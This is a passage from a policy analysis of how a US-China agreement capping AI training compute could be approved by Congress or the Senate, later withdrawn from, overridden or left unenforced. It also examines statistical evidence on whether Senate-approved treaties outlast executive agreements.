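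The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes much closer. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Computation is an input, so the center could turn the example agreement's cap into a domestic rule. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check compliance. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills, none provides for sending incident reports to a foreign government or admitting foreign inspectors, so Congress would have to add both provisions.

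Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the center could not impose a cap until September 2028, four months before Trump leaves office. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders halting development almost immediately, but an emergency power is a poor basis for a permanent limit.

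None of these bills is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that members had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The proposals also differ on state AI laws. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override them, whereas the three bills above would leave stronger state laws in place. Any bill that has not passed will expire when this Congress ends in January.

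If something like the SAFE AI Act became law for domestic reasons, the president could use it much as Obama used the Clean Air Act, but the statute would be much better suited to the purpose. The president could promise China a cap and have the regulator impose it without a new vote in Congress. A successor who wanted to remove the cap would normally have to propose a new rule, consider public comments and defend the reasons in court. That could take a year or more, while an executive order can be revoked in a day.

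### One vote or two

Until such a law exists, both houses of Congress must vote for an enforceable cap, whichever approval route the president chooses. A single statute can approve a congressional-executive agreement and implement it, as happened with NAFTA, so members would know exactly what they were requiring companies to do.

A treaty normally needs two votes that require different majorities, first in the Senate alone and then in both houses. House members have no say in the first vote, so they may use the second to get something unrelated, as they tried to do with Iran sanctions in 1997.

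The president also has to decide whether to ratify once the Senate consents or wait for Congress to pass the implementing law. Clinton ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before the implementing law passed, which left the country unable to keep its promises. Ronald Reagan waited in the case of the Genocide Convention, as the Senate had asked. The Senate consented in February 1986, Congress passed the implementing law in the autumn of 1988, and the United States ratified that November. Waiting avoided a breach, but it took 33 months, a delay that would be hard to accept for a training cap.

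Congress can shorten the wait by passing the implementing law first, to take effect when the treaty enters into force. A sole executive agreement would need the same law, but the members voting on it would have played no part in approving the agreement. Whichever route the president used, the law itself should set the initial cap and apply it from the first day. If Congress left the cap to an agency, companies could continue larger training runs while officials wrote the regulations.

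## How later US governments withdraw from or override an agreement

A later US government can abandon an agreement in three ways, even if Congress has written its terms into law. The president can send the other parties notice of withdrawal, which ends the country's obligations under international law. Congress can pass a conflicting statute, which changes domestic law but leaves the country bound under international law. Officials can also stop enforcing the domestic rules, which may be unlawful but requires no notice or vote.

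The president controls notice and most enforcement, while a later statute has to pass Congress.

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | Later statute | Non-enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Ends the obligation; presidents no longer ask the Senate | Overrides any provision that courts apply directly | Breaches the treaty and any implementing law |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ends the obligation, but the statute may survive | Amends or repeals the approving law | Breaches the agreement and the statute |
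| Sole executive agreement | Ends the obligation; hardly anyone disputes the president's power | Overrides the agreement | Breaches the agreement |
| Non-binding commitment | Unnecessary | Can forbid or defund what the president promised | Breaches no international obligation |

### What international law requires of a notice

About 70 per cent of modern treaties contain a withdrawal clause, according to an estimate cited in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Bradley, 2018). The clause usually requires notice, such as six months for NAFTA and a year for NATO.

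Without such a clause, leaving is harder. A party can leave if the others agree, if another party commits a serious breach, or if circumstances change fundamentally, but courts interpret the last ground narrowly. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran, 2023) describes Hungary's attempt to abandon a 1977 treaty on a river project, partly on the ground that environmental law had since developed. The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 1997 because such developments were not completely unforeseen. A government that tried to leave an AI agreement because the technology had advanced would probably lose too, since everyone negotiating such an agreement expects the technology to advance.

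Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a notice of withdrawal without proving any special authority, but Congress cannot send one. Other governments have little reason to ask whether Congress approved. Bradley points out that withdrawal has no counterpart to Article 46, the narrow rule that lets a state challenge its own consent to a treaty for violating its constitution. If a president gave China proper notice in defiance of an American statute, China could treat the agreement as over.

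### How presidents came to decide alone

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In 1793 Alexander Hamilton argued that the president could suspend the alliance with France, and James Madison replied that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty than any other law. In 1798, shortly before an undeclared naval war with France, Congress declared the French treaties no longer binding. It has never again tried to end a treaty directly by statute.

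For the rest of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually acted together. In 1846 Congress authorised President Polk to end an agreement with Britain on the Oregon territory, and in 1855 the Senate alone authorised the end of a treaty with Denmark. Sometimes approval came after the president had acted. In 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, Abraham Lincoln gave Britain notice that the United States would leave an 1817 agreement limiting warships on the Great Lakes. Senators argued over whether he had the power to do so, and Congress then approved the notice. Lincoln's government withdrew it before the six-month notice period ended, and the agreement is still in force.

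In 1899 William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress, and he may have been the first president to end treaty terms alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) quotes a 1909 State Department memorandum that still described joint action as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Franklin Roosevelt ended treaties alone much more often, and his successors made this normal practice. Most of the treaties they ended were obscure or obsolete, and Congress rarely objected.

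Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in August 2019, six months after President Trump gave notice. Taheran counts at least twelve major agreements that the first Trump administration left, including five Article II treaties. The required two-thirds Senate vote makes a treaty hard to join, but that requirement does not apply to withdrawal.

The case that reached the Supreme Court began in December 1978, when President Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Congress had asked to be consulted first, but only in a non-binding provision. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court held that Carter needed Congress's participation to end the treaty, but an appeals court disagreed.

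In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question. Justice Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote for dismissal, but his reason was that Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have a duty to settle the dispute. The Court therefore did not stop the president's practice or declare it lawful, and it did not decide what would happen if Congress passed a law against a withdrawal.

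### Open Skies and the claim of exclusive power

In 2019 Congress expected President Trump to withdraw from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The Senate had consented to the treaty in 1993. Congress required the administration to inform it at least 120 days before giving notice to the other parties. The administration instead informed Congress and the other parties on the same day, 22 May 2020.

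The treaty required six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, 59 days before Joe Biden became president. If the administration had followed the law by telling Congress in May and then waiting 120 days, it could not have given notice until 19 September, and the United States would have remained a party until March 2021. The law would not have stopped Trump from giving notice, but Biden could have cancelled it before the withdrawal took effect.

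The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the administration in an opinion later that year. Its earlier opinion, *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018), had concluded that a president could leave an agreement under its withdrawal clause if Congress had not limited that power. The 2020 opinion went further, claiming that withdrawal is an exclusive presidential power that Congress cannot limit, and that even the 120-day rule was therefore unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, this appears to be the first time the executive branch publicly made that claim. The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, but executive officials have traditionally treated such opinions as binding on themselves.

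The claim that a president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate depends on the president's role as the country's only voice in diplomacy. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted that the president alone has the power to recognise foreign states, because the country must speak with one voice on recognition. The government can also argue that Senate approval is not always needed to end something that required it to begin, since the Senate must approve many senior officials but the president can generally dismiss them alone.

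The history weakens the Office's position. Presidents obeyed congressional directions to end agreements for much of the nineteenth century, and some later presidents did too. In 1986 Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and ordered the Secretary of State to end a tax treaty and an aviation agreement with South Africa, and the Secretary complied. Bradley, who defends the president's power to withdraw when Congress is silent, concludes from this record that Congress can restrict it. In *Zivotofsky*, the Supreme Court also expressly avoided endorsing a general presidential power over diplomacy. Communicating a withdrawal is plainly the president's job, but that doesn't mean only the president may have a say in whether to withdraw.

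### The NATO law and the problem of who can sue

In December 2023 Congress rejected the 2020 opinion's claim as it applied to the North Atlantic Treaty. Section 1250A of the defence act for 2024 forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days in advance. No earlier statute appears to have prohibited a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty. Trump has since threatened to leave NATO, and *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO*, by Jack Goldsmith and Curtis Bradley in Executive Functions, discusses whether he could.

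Someone would have to persuade a court to enforce the law. The government would first argue, as in *Goldwater*, that the dispute was a political question. That argument is weaker now because Congress has taken the formal action whose absence troubled Powell. The Supreme Court also held in its earlier *Zivotofsky* decision, in 2012, that judges can decide whether a foreign policy statute is constitutional, as they do with other statutes, even when it concerns something as sensitive as the status of Jerusalem.

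Standing is the bigger obstacle. A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. When thirty-two members of the House challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a court dismissed the case partly because any injury was to Congress as an institution, not to the members personally. A suit authorised by the whole House or Senate would have a better chance. An early Senate version of section 1250A included a procedure for authorising such a suit, but negotiators removed it from the final text. A chamber would now have to vote to sue after the president had acted, and the president's party might control that chamber.

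Some private plaintiffs might have a stronger case for standing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that if the US left NATO, people who relied on NATO visas or on simplified rules for selling to NATO countries might claim an injury. If a president left an AI agreement and so ended the cap, a developer that had planned around it might complain that its rivals could now outspend it. Courts have sometimes accepted commercial harm from unlawfully permitted competition as an injury, but the developer would have to show that the withdrawal itself caused the loss. A citizen worried about unsafe AI would almost certainly lack standing, because the danger falls on everyone.

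Even a court victory might not restore the agreement. A judge could order the president to cancel a notice that had not yet taken effect, but a case could easily outlast a six-month notice period, and by then the other parties might be free of their obligations too. A judge also could not easily make a reluctant president share incident reports or send inspectors to China. A restriction like section 1250A would still be worth having, mainly because a president who withdrew anyway would be openly breaking a law, and members of Congress could respond by blocking nominations or funding.

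Congress or the Senate could attach such a restriction on withdrawal when it approves an agreement. By ratifying the agreement, the president would accept the restriction, which would make it harder for a successor to call it an intrusion on presidential power. Hathaway thinks Congress may require a new statute for withdrawal, but probably may not let the two houses decide by a vote without the president's signature. That would resemble the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*.

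### Whether a vote of both houses makes leaving harder

Hathaway argues that congressional-executive agreements are generally harder to leave than treaties. She accepts that a president can end the international commitment if Congress has not forbidden it. But the president cannot repeal the statute on which the agreement rests, and must keep carrying out what it requires. Congress can therefore commit the country to actions that continue after the agreement ends. John Yoo and some other scholars go further, arguing that a president cannot withdraw from such an agreement without Congress because doing so would amount to repealing a statute.

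Bradley's article mainly replies to the stronger claim. He observes that these scholars would let the president withdraw from NAFTA unilaterally if the Senate had approved it as a treaty, yet they think the president cannot do so because a simple majority of both houses approved it. This seems backwards, since the treaty procedure is more demanding.

First, they argue that only Congress may regulate foreign commerce, so only Congress can end a trade agreement. Bradley replies that treaties have regulated commerce since the founding, and that presidents have ended such treaties alone, as Roosevelt did with Italy in 1936 and Reagan with Nicaragua in 1985. Second, they treat the agreement as a statute. Bradley answers that Congress cannot make an international agreement by itself. It adds its approval to the president's power to make one, much as the Senate does for a treaty, and the president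 can end the agreement without changing the law that approved it. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly calls the agreement and the law "two distinct instruments".

Practice also supports him. Congress approved American membership of the International Labour Organization by statute in 1934, and the Ford administration gave notice to leave in 1975 without asking Congress, although some members opposed the decision. The United States joined UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in the same way in 1946. Reagan took the country out in 1984, George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, Trump left in 2018 and Biden rejoined in 2023. Trump gave notice again in July 2025, and this third withdrawal takes effect at the end of this month.

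These exits are a problem for Yoo's position but not for Hathaway's, because she agrees that a president can usually give notice. Her argument depends on the statute surviving withdrawal, and the trade laws are bad examples of that. The law implementing the agreement with South Korea lapses when the agreement does. Public Citizen's *Presidential Authority to Terminate NAFTA Without Congressional Approval* explains that leaving NAFTA would have cancelled Congress's approval and ended five important parts of the implementing law. Congress even required agreements under the fast-track procedure to let a party leave, after an initial period, on no more than six months' notice.

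Bradley's argument about approval routes is stronger than Hathaway's. What survives the end of an agreement depends on the wording of the statute, whichever route the president used to approve the agreement. A statute that outlives an agreement does make the policy more durable, as Hathaway says, but Congress can also pass such a statute to implement a treaty. If the United States left the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1998 law against chemical weapons would remain until Congress repealed it. After Carter ended the Taiwan defence treaty, Congress preserved part of the policy by passing a law that promised Taiwan defensive weapons.

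If the president withdrew from the example agreement but the domestic law stayed in force, the cap on AI training would still bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Congress would probably avoid this by making the cap expire with the agreement, as it did with trade preferences. But then a single presidential notice would end both the international obligation and the domestic rule. Congress could reasonably keep the requirement to report incidents to the American government, since it makes sense even without China's participation.

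Critics have called expiry clauses of this kind unconstitutional because the Supreme Court held in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) that Congress may not let a president cancel parts of a statute. Bradley replies that the law in that case let the president reject Congress's spending decisions within days, on the same facts Congress had considered. He argues that a law that expires with an agreement depends on a later event, and a president who ends the agreement triggers a condition that Congress chose.

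### Two climate agreements

Comparing the Paris Agreement with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a good test of whether Senate approval makes withdrawal harder. The Senate consented only to the convention, but the two agreements cover the same subject and have almost identical withdrawal clauses, and the same president moved to withdraw from both.

Under both clauses, a party must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave Paris, but the agreement had been in force only since November 2016, so he waited until the first permitted day, 4 November 2019, to give notice. As 21st Century Chronicle reported, the exit took effect on 4 November 2020 and the United States returned under Biden 107 days later, on 19 February 2021.

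The second exit was much faster because the three years had already passed. Trump gave notice a week after returning to office, and the United States left on 27 January 2026. The withdrawal clause kept the country in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term but only a year of his second.

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The one-year notice period began only with the formal notice of 27 February 2026, so the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The United States is still a party, and Trump could cancel the notice at any time in the next twelve weeks. No other country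 has announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

The Senate's consent made no difference to the procedure for leaving. In each case a president gave notice alone, and the notice took a year to take effect. Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, argued for a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement would normally require as much participation by Congress as joining it had. Trump could then have left the Paris Agreement on his own authority, but not the convention. Presidents do not follow the principle and no court has imposed it, though it is appealing as constitutional design.

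The convention did last longer. Trump did not withdraw from it during his first term, while withdrawing from Paris was one of his first major foreign policy decisions. The Senate's approval may have protected the convention, or it may have survived because it required so little of the United States, but two agreements are too few to tell which.

### Coming back

Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement by sending the United Nations a document on his first day in office, and this took effect thirty days later. Rejoining the climate convention would be legally harder because it is unclear whether the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid.

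*Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) argues that, except in limited circumstances, a later president can rely on the Senate's original consent to rejoin a treaty, because a president's withdrawal ends the country's membership but does not cancel the Senate's resolution. This fits with how consent works before ratification: Reagan did not need a second vote on the Genocide Convention, despite his long delay in ratifying it. A senator might object that the consent covered one act of joining and was used up in 1992. It is also uncomfortable to rely on a vote held more than thirty years ago, when almost none of the present members were in the Senate. But a Senate that dislikes the idea can state in its resolution that its consent covers joining only once.

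If Galbraith is right, a president who took office on 20 January 2029 could apply to rejoin the climate convention that day and be a party again by 20 April. Otherwise, the president would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so leaving the convention has also made returning to Paris slower and legally less certain. The record is clearer for agreements that Congress approved by statute. Carter rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1980 without a new vote in Congress.

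The option to rejoin makes a withdrawal less final, but only if the agreement still exists. In Lawfare, Galbraith applied her argument to the Open Skies Treaty, but in May 2021 the Biden administration decided not to rejoin, citing Russian violations, and Russia left that December. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would end when either country left. The Senate's earlier consent would then be of little use, because China would have to agree again and might want different terms.

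A temporary withdrawal could also do lasting damage. During its 107 days outside the Paris Agreement, the United States emitted about as much carbon dioxide as it would have inside it. If a cap on AI training lapsed for that long, a developer might complete a very large training run, and the resulting model would still exist after the next president restored the cap.

### Overriding an agreement by statute

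Congress can override an agreement in domestic law while the United States remains a party to it. Under the last-in-time rule, courts follow whichever came later when a federal statute conflicts with a treaty provision that they apply directly. The same rule covers congressional-executive agreements. Judges interpret a statute to avoid a conflict if they reasonably can, so Congress has to make the conflict clear. The United States remains bound to the other parties until the president withdraws, so a successful override puts it in breach.

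This rule has worked against China. A treaty of 1880 protected the right of Chinese labourers already living in the United States to leave and return. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years, went to China in 1887 with a certificate allowing him to return. In October 1888, a week before his ship arrived, Congress cancelled all such certificates. Chinese diplomats protested. The Supreme Court accepted in 1889 that the new law contradicted the treaty but upheld it, which left him with no remedy in American courts.

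Congress would probably override the example agreement by passing a bill that repeals or raises the cap. The bill would need a House majority, 60 senators to end a filibuster, and the president's signature. Forty-one senators could therefore block the bill, but they could not stop the president from giving notice of withdrawal. A president who supported the agreement could also veto the bill.

Cutting funding is easier than repealing the law. Agencies generally need new funding every year, so a majority in either house could refuse to pay for inspectors. The cap would remain law, but far fewer people would check compliance.

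### When officials stop enforcing the rules

A president can weaken an agreement even faster by telling officials not to enforce it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and it helps the United States meet its obligations under a 1997 anti-bribery convention. The convention bars governments from letting national economic interests influence enforcement. In February 2025 Trump ordered a pause of up to 180 days in new investigations under the Act, arguing that it harmed American competitiveness. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines. The United States did not give notice that it was withdrawing from the convention, and Congress did not change the law.

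The Constitution requires presidents to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Bradley concludes that a president therefore cannot simply declare that a treaty still in force no longer has effect at home. Yoo and another Justice Department lawyer claimed in 2001 that presidents could suspend treaties whenever they thought it in the national interest, but the department disavowed that claim in January 2009. But failing to enforce a law is harder to challenge than openly suspending it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

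An administration that disliked the training cap could leave inspection posts vacant, delay warrants or accept companies' own figures. Companies would still take a risk by exceeding the cap. The usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, so a new administration could prosecute them for training runs that the previous one had ignored. That threat would restrain companies more late in a president's term than at the start, and a company that expected the same party to win again might ignore it.

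## Whether Senate-approved treaties last longer: the statistical evidence

A president can leave a Senate-approved treaty as easily as any other agreement with the same withdrawal clause. Treaties could still last longer, because getting the votes of two-thirds of the Senate takes a great deal of effort, and presidents may make that effort only for agreements they intend to keep.

### Approval as a costly signal

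*The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) argued that treaties are a "costly signal" that a president means to comply. A foreign government cannot observe a president's intentions, but it can see what the president is willing to give up for Senate approval. As an invented example, suppose the other side's trust is worth 10 units to a president who plans to keep an agreement, but only 3 to one who plans to drop it within a year. If Senate approval takes 5 units' worth of favours and time, only the first president will seek it, so the other government can infer that a president who submits a treaty is serious. Nyarko also cites the law professor John Setear, who in 2002 compared the political burdens of the American routes.

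The theory predicts that treaties will outlast executive agreements. The gap should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate, because approval is then harder to win. It should also be wider for executive agreements that Congress authorised in advance, because those need no new votes.

Hathaway, by contrast, thought congressional-executive agreements could be more durable than treaties, because the statute behind them can survive a withdrawal. *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), a reply to her critics, pointed out that even her critics claimed only that the two forms were about equally durable. Some political scientists have assumed that presidents use treaties when they have the votes and executive agreements when they don't. If so, the form should not affect how long an agreement lasts.

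It also matters how a difficult approval procedure would make an agreement last. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A president sinks costs before the agreement starts, and other governments can infer something about that president's intentions from the effort spent on approval. Tying hands attaches a penalty to breaking the agreement later, whoever is in office. If Trump fought for Senate approval of an AI treaty and won, China would learn a good deal about his intentions but little about the next president's. The vote would restrain the next president only if the senators who had supported the treaty were prepared to impose a political penalty for leaving it.

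### Counting the agreements that ended

Nyarko tested these ideas with *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of American agreements, which includes executive agreements despite its title. He counted an agreement as ended if it appeared in one year's list but not the next. The data cover 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012, of which about 5 per cent, or roughly 400, were Article II treaties. A fifth of the 7,966 agreements had ended by the close of the period.

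The study compares hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year. Nyarko's dataset has 129,518 records, one per agreement per year, and about 1,600 of them mark the end of an agreement. The average hazard rate was therefore about 1.2 per cent a year.

Simply comparing the average for treaties with the average for executive agreements could mislead. For example, 94 per cent of extradition agreements are treaties. If countries rarely end extradition agreements of any kind, treaties will look durable because of their subject. Nyarko therefore used the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare patients on different treatments:

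h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard for an agreement that has been in force for t years, and h₀(t) is a baseline hazard for agreements of that age, which can rise or fall over time in any pattern. Each x describes a characteristic of the agreement, such as 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and each β measures that characteristic's effect. A negative β lowers the hazard, and a β of −0.69, for instance, halves it at every age.

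Nyarko controlled for the agreement's subject (in 38 groups), the partner country, the president who signed, and that president's strength in the Senate. One version of the model measured Senate strength by the share of seats held by the president's party and whether the parties divided control of the government. Another used a score that multiplies each party's seats by how consistently its members vote together, then subtracts the opposition's total from that of the president's party. If treaties lasted longer only because governments customarily use them for certain subjects, controlling for subject should have removed the difference. If presidents used treaties only when they had the votes, the Senate controls should have removed it.

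### What Nyarko found

Treaties ended less often than comparable executive agreements in every version of the analysis, including one that used a second statistical model. *Treaties in Force* does not distinguish sole executive agreements from congressional-executive ones, so Nyarko also tested the worst case, assuming that the sole ones were the tenth of executive agreements that ended soonest. Treaties still lasted longer when these were removed.

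Nyarko illustrated the size of the effect with a "typical" agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan. In the working paper's conclusion, the estimated probability that such an agreement ended between 1982 and 2012 is 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.14 and 0.4 for what appears to be the same probability.

The second pair is probably right. The paper's figures of 0.15 and 0.5 come from a graph of the cumulative hazard, which adds up the hazards over the years. The paper describes this sum as a probability, but it isn't one, because it can exceed 1. If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability that an agreement has ended is 1 − e^(−H), which converts 0.15 and 0.5 to 0.14 and 0.39. On that reading, about one in seven treaties would have ended, compared with two in five executive agreements. The gap is smaller than the conclusion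 states but still large.

The treaty figure is also partly a projection. Only 1 per cent of the defence agreements in the data were treaties, so the figure is based mainly on treaties on other subjects. An AI agreement that limited military training runs would raise the same difficulty, because there are few comparable treaties.

The evidence for the theory's second prediction is weak. In the working paper, a treaty's hazard was about 27 per cent of a comparable executive agreement's when the president had weak support in the Senate (coefficient −1.315) and 31 per cent when support was strong (−1.171). The difference is slight, though in the direction Martin's theory predicts. Nyarko called this evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and never had two-thirds. The published article omits the comparison.

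The published article separates the agreements that Congress authorised in advance from those it approved afterwards. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko* (Cohen, 2019), agreements authorised in advance tended to end sooner, while those approved afterwards may last about as long as treaties. This fits the third prediction, because later approval also requires the president to win votes. It is also encouraging for the congressional route for AI, since the example agreement would probably need Congress to approve the finished text. But the sample is small. The comparison covers only agreements signed up to 2000, and only five of the approving statutes dealt with anything other than trade. One of those five approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985.

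### From thirty years to one presidential term

Thirty years is too long a period for judging an AI agreement. The 30-year estimates can be converted to a four-year presidential term if the hazard, meaning the chance that an agreement still in force ends in a given year, is constant. If p is the probability of ending within 30 years, the yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/30), and the probability of ending within four years is 1 − (1 − p)^(4/30).

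| Estimate | Form | Ends within 30 years | Yearly hazard | Ends within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper's conclusion | Treaty | 15% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Working paper's conclusion | Executive agreement | 50% | 2.3% | 9% |
| Corrected for cumulative hazard | Treaty | 14% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Corrected for cumulative hazard | Executive agreement | 40% | 1.7% | 7% |

Over one term, the risk for treaties is about five percentage points lower on the corrected figures, or seven on the original ones. These figures assume a constant hazard, which is doubtful. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average, whereas a constant hazard would have produced an average nearer ten, so the early years are probably riskier than the table shows.

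### Why agreements leave the list

*Treaties in Force* does not give the reason an agreement has disappeared from the list. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, both may have agreed to end it, its term may have expired, or a new agreement may have replaced it. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, objected that only an American withdrawal clearly reflects on American reliability. The START I arms control treaty, for example, ran its full term and expired in December 2009, but Nyarko's study treats this the same way as a withdrawal. Nyarko answers that governments may choose an early expiry date because they doubt one another's reliability. Governments sometimes do this, but nobody knows how often.

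The list can also make agreements look more durable than they are. A government may break an agreement for years, or forget that it exists, without the State Department removing it from the list. Swaine calls the forgotten ones "zombie pacts". If officials stopped enforcing a cap on AI training but nobody gave notice of withdrawal, the study's method would record the agreement as durable.

The most damaging criticism comes from Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), which points out that Nyarko's controls leave out how long the parties meant the agreement to last. For example, by 1967 the United States had made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods. Each ended on schedule, and the next one changed the products and quantities. A study that counts endings would record these as repeated failures, even though the relationship was stable.

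A short treaty term can also make a deeper commitment possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas for each producing country. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Both groups could accept the quotas because they would renegotiate them within a few years, which they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over that time. By contrast, Koremenos argues, some human rights treaties can last indefinitely because they require so little of the United States.

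Koremenos had data to support the point. A random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series included 76 in which the United States took part. Among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term, and far more likely to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably. The sample is small and covers the years from 1925 to 2004, so it cannot show how much of Nyarko's gap comes from expiry dates.

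Expiry clauses could account for the whole difference. Suppose that 14 per cent of both treaties and executive agreements ended early for political reasons, and that 30 per cent of the remaining executive agreements, but no treaties, expired during the period under their own terms. About 60 per cent of executive agreements (0.86 × 0.70) would still be in force, and 40 per cent would have ended. These figures match Nyarko's corrected ones, even though the approval route has no effect in this example on whether governments keep their commitments. To find out whether something like this happened, a researcher would need to read the agreements and record their expiry clauses.

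The United States and China have also signed successive agreements. Their 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement had a 30-year term, and a 2015 agreement replaced it two months before that term ended. An AI agreement would probably need much shorter terms, because a cap on computation can become outdated quickly. If the two countries signed successive two-year agreements for a decade and complied with all of them, Nyarko's method would count five endings. The same method would count a single treaty as surviving even if both sides ignored it after the first year.

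### Which agreements become treaties

Even a perfect measure of durability would not show whether Senate approval makes agreements last or whether agreements that would have lasted anyway tend to become treaties. Taylor's account of the Senate suggests the second explanation, since nearly all the treaties that won approval passed without opposition. A later president has little reason to leave an agreement that no senator opposed.

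Cohen suggests that presidents may risk a Senate vote mainly when losing it would do them little harm. The Obama administration submitted the disabilities convention, which it presented as reflecting existing American law, to the Senate as a treaty. It did not do so with the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal, which mattered more to Obama.

Senators may also choose the form themselves, which is a problem for the signalling theory because the signal is supposed to come from the president. Nyarko cited three cases in which other countries had demanded a treaty, and Swaine disputed all of them. For the SALT II arms control agreement of 1979, the pressure for a treaty came from the Senate, not from Moscow. In 2002 Russia wanted binding limits on nuclear weapons where the Bush administration had offered parallel promises, but it was American senators who insisted on Article II. The Philippines did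 want the US Senate to consider an agreement on military bases, but mainly because it thought Philippine law required this. The American side resisted Senate consideration, and the Philippine Senate rejected the agreement.

Foreign governments therefore seem to have rarely insisted on approval by the Senate rather than by both houses of Congress. If China did not care which form the United States used, an American president would gain little by choosing the one that is harder to get approved. China might care more than most governments, given how often American policy towards it changes, but Swaine's cases do not show whether it does.

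Nyarko's controls rule out the simplest kinds of selection, because adding the subject of the agreement did not change the results much. For selection to explain the whole gap, it would have to be stronger among agreements on the same subject than between subjects. That is quite possible, because the subject groups are broad. The defence group, for instance, includes agreements on naval vessels as well as those on NATO and Open Skies.

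Treaty status may also itself make agreements last longer, regardless of how difficult it is to win Senate votes. Nyarko compares treaties to the "pinky swear" that children treat as more serious than an ordinary promise. Linking fingers takes no effort, but a child who always keeps such promises has a reason to go on keeping them. If presidents have reserved treaties for their most serious promises, breaking one could damage the country's reputation more than breaking an executive agreement. But this would not restrain a president who did not care about that reputation.

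### Applying the averages to an AI agreement

Nyarko's data end in 2012, before the first Trump administration's withdrawals. Article II treaties made up a far higher share of the major agreements that administration left than the 5 per cent in Nyarko's data. Major agreements are more likely to be Article II treaties, so this does not mean that treaties are less durable. But the withdrawals show that Senate approval gives limited protection to an agreement that a president actively dislikes. Most of the agreements in Nyarko's data never met such opposition, because few people outside the agencies concerned had heard of them.

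The five-point advantage in the table is therefore a poor estimate for the example agreement. A contested cap on AI training would face a much higher risk of ending than a routine defence agreement, whatever its form. Suppose an executive agreement on AI had a 30 per cent chance of ending during the next president's term. If a treaty had about 30 per cent of the executive agreement's hazard, as Nyarko's coefficients suggest, its risk would be about 10 per cent. That advantage of twenty percentage points would justify considerable effort to win Senate approval. But if expiry dates and selection explain the whole gap, a treaty would have no advantage.

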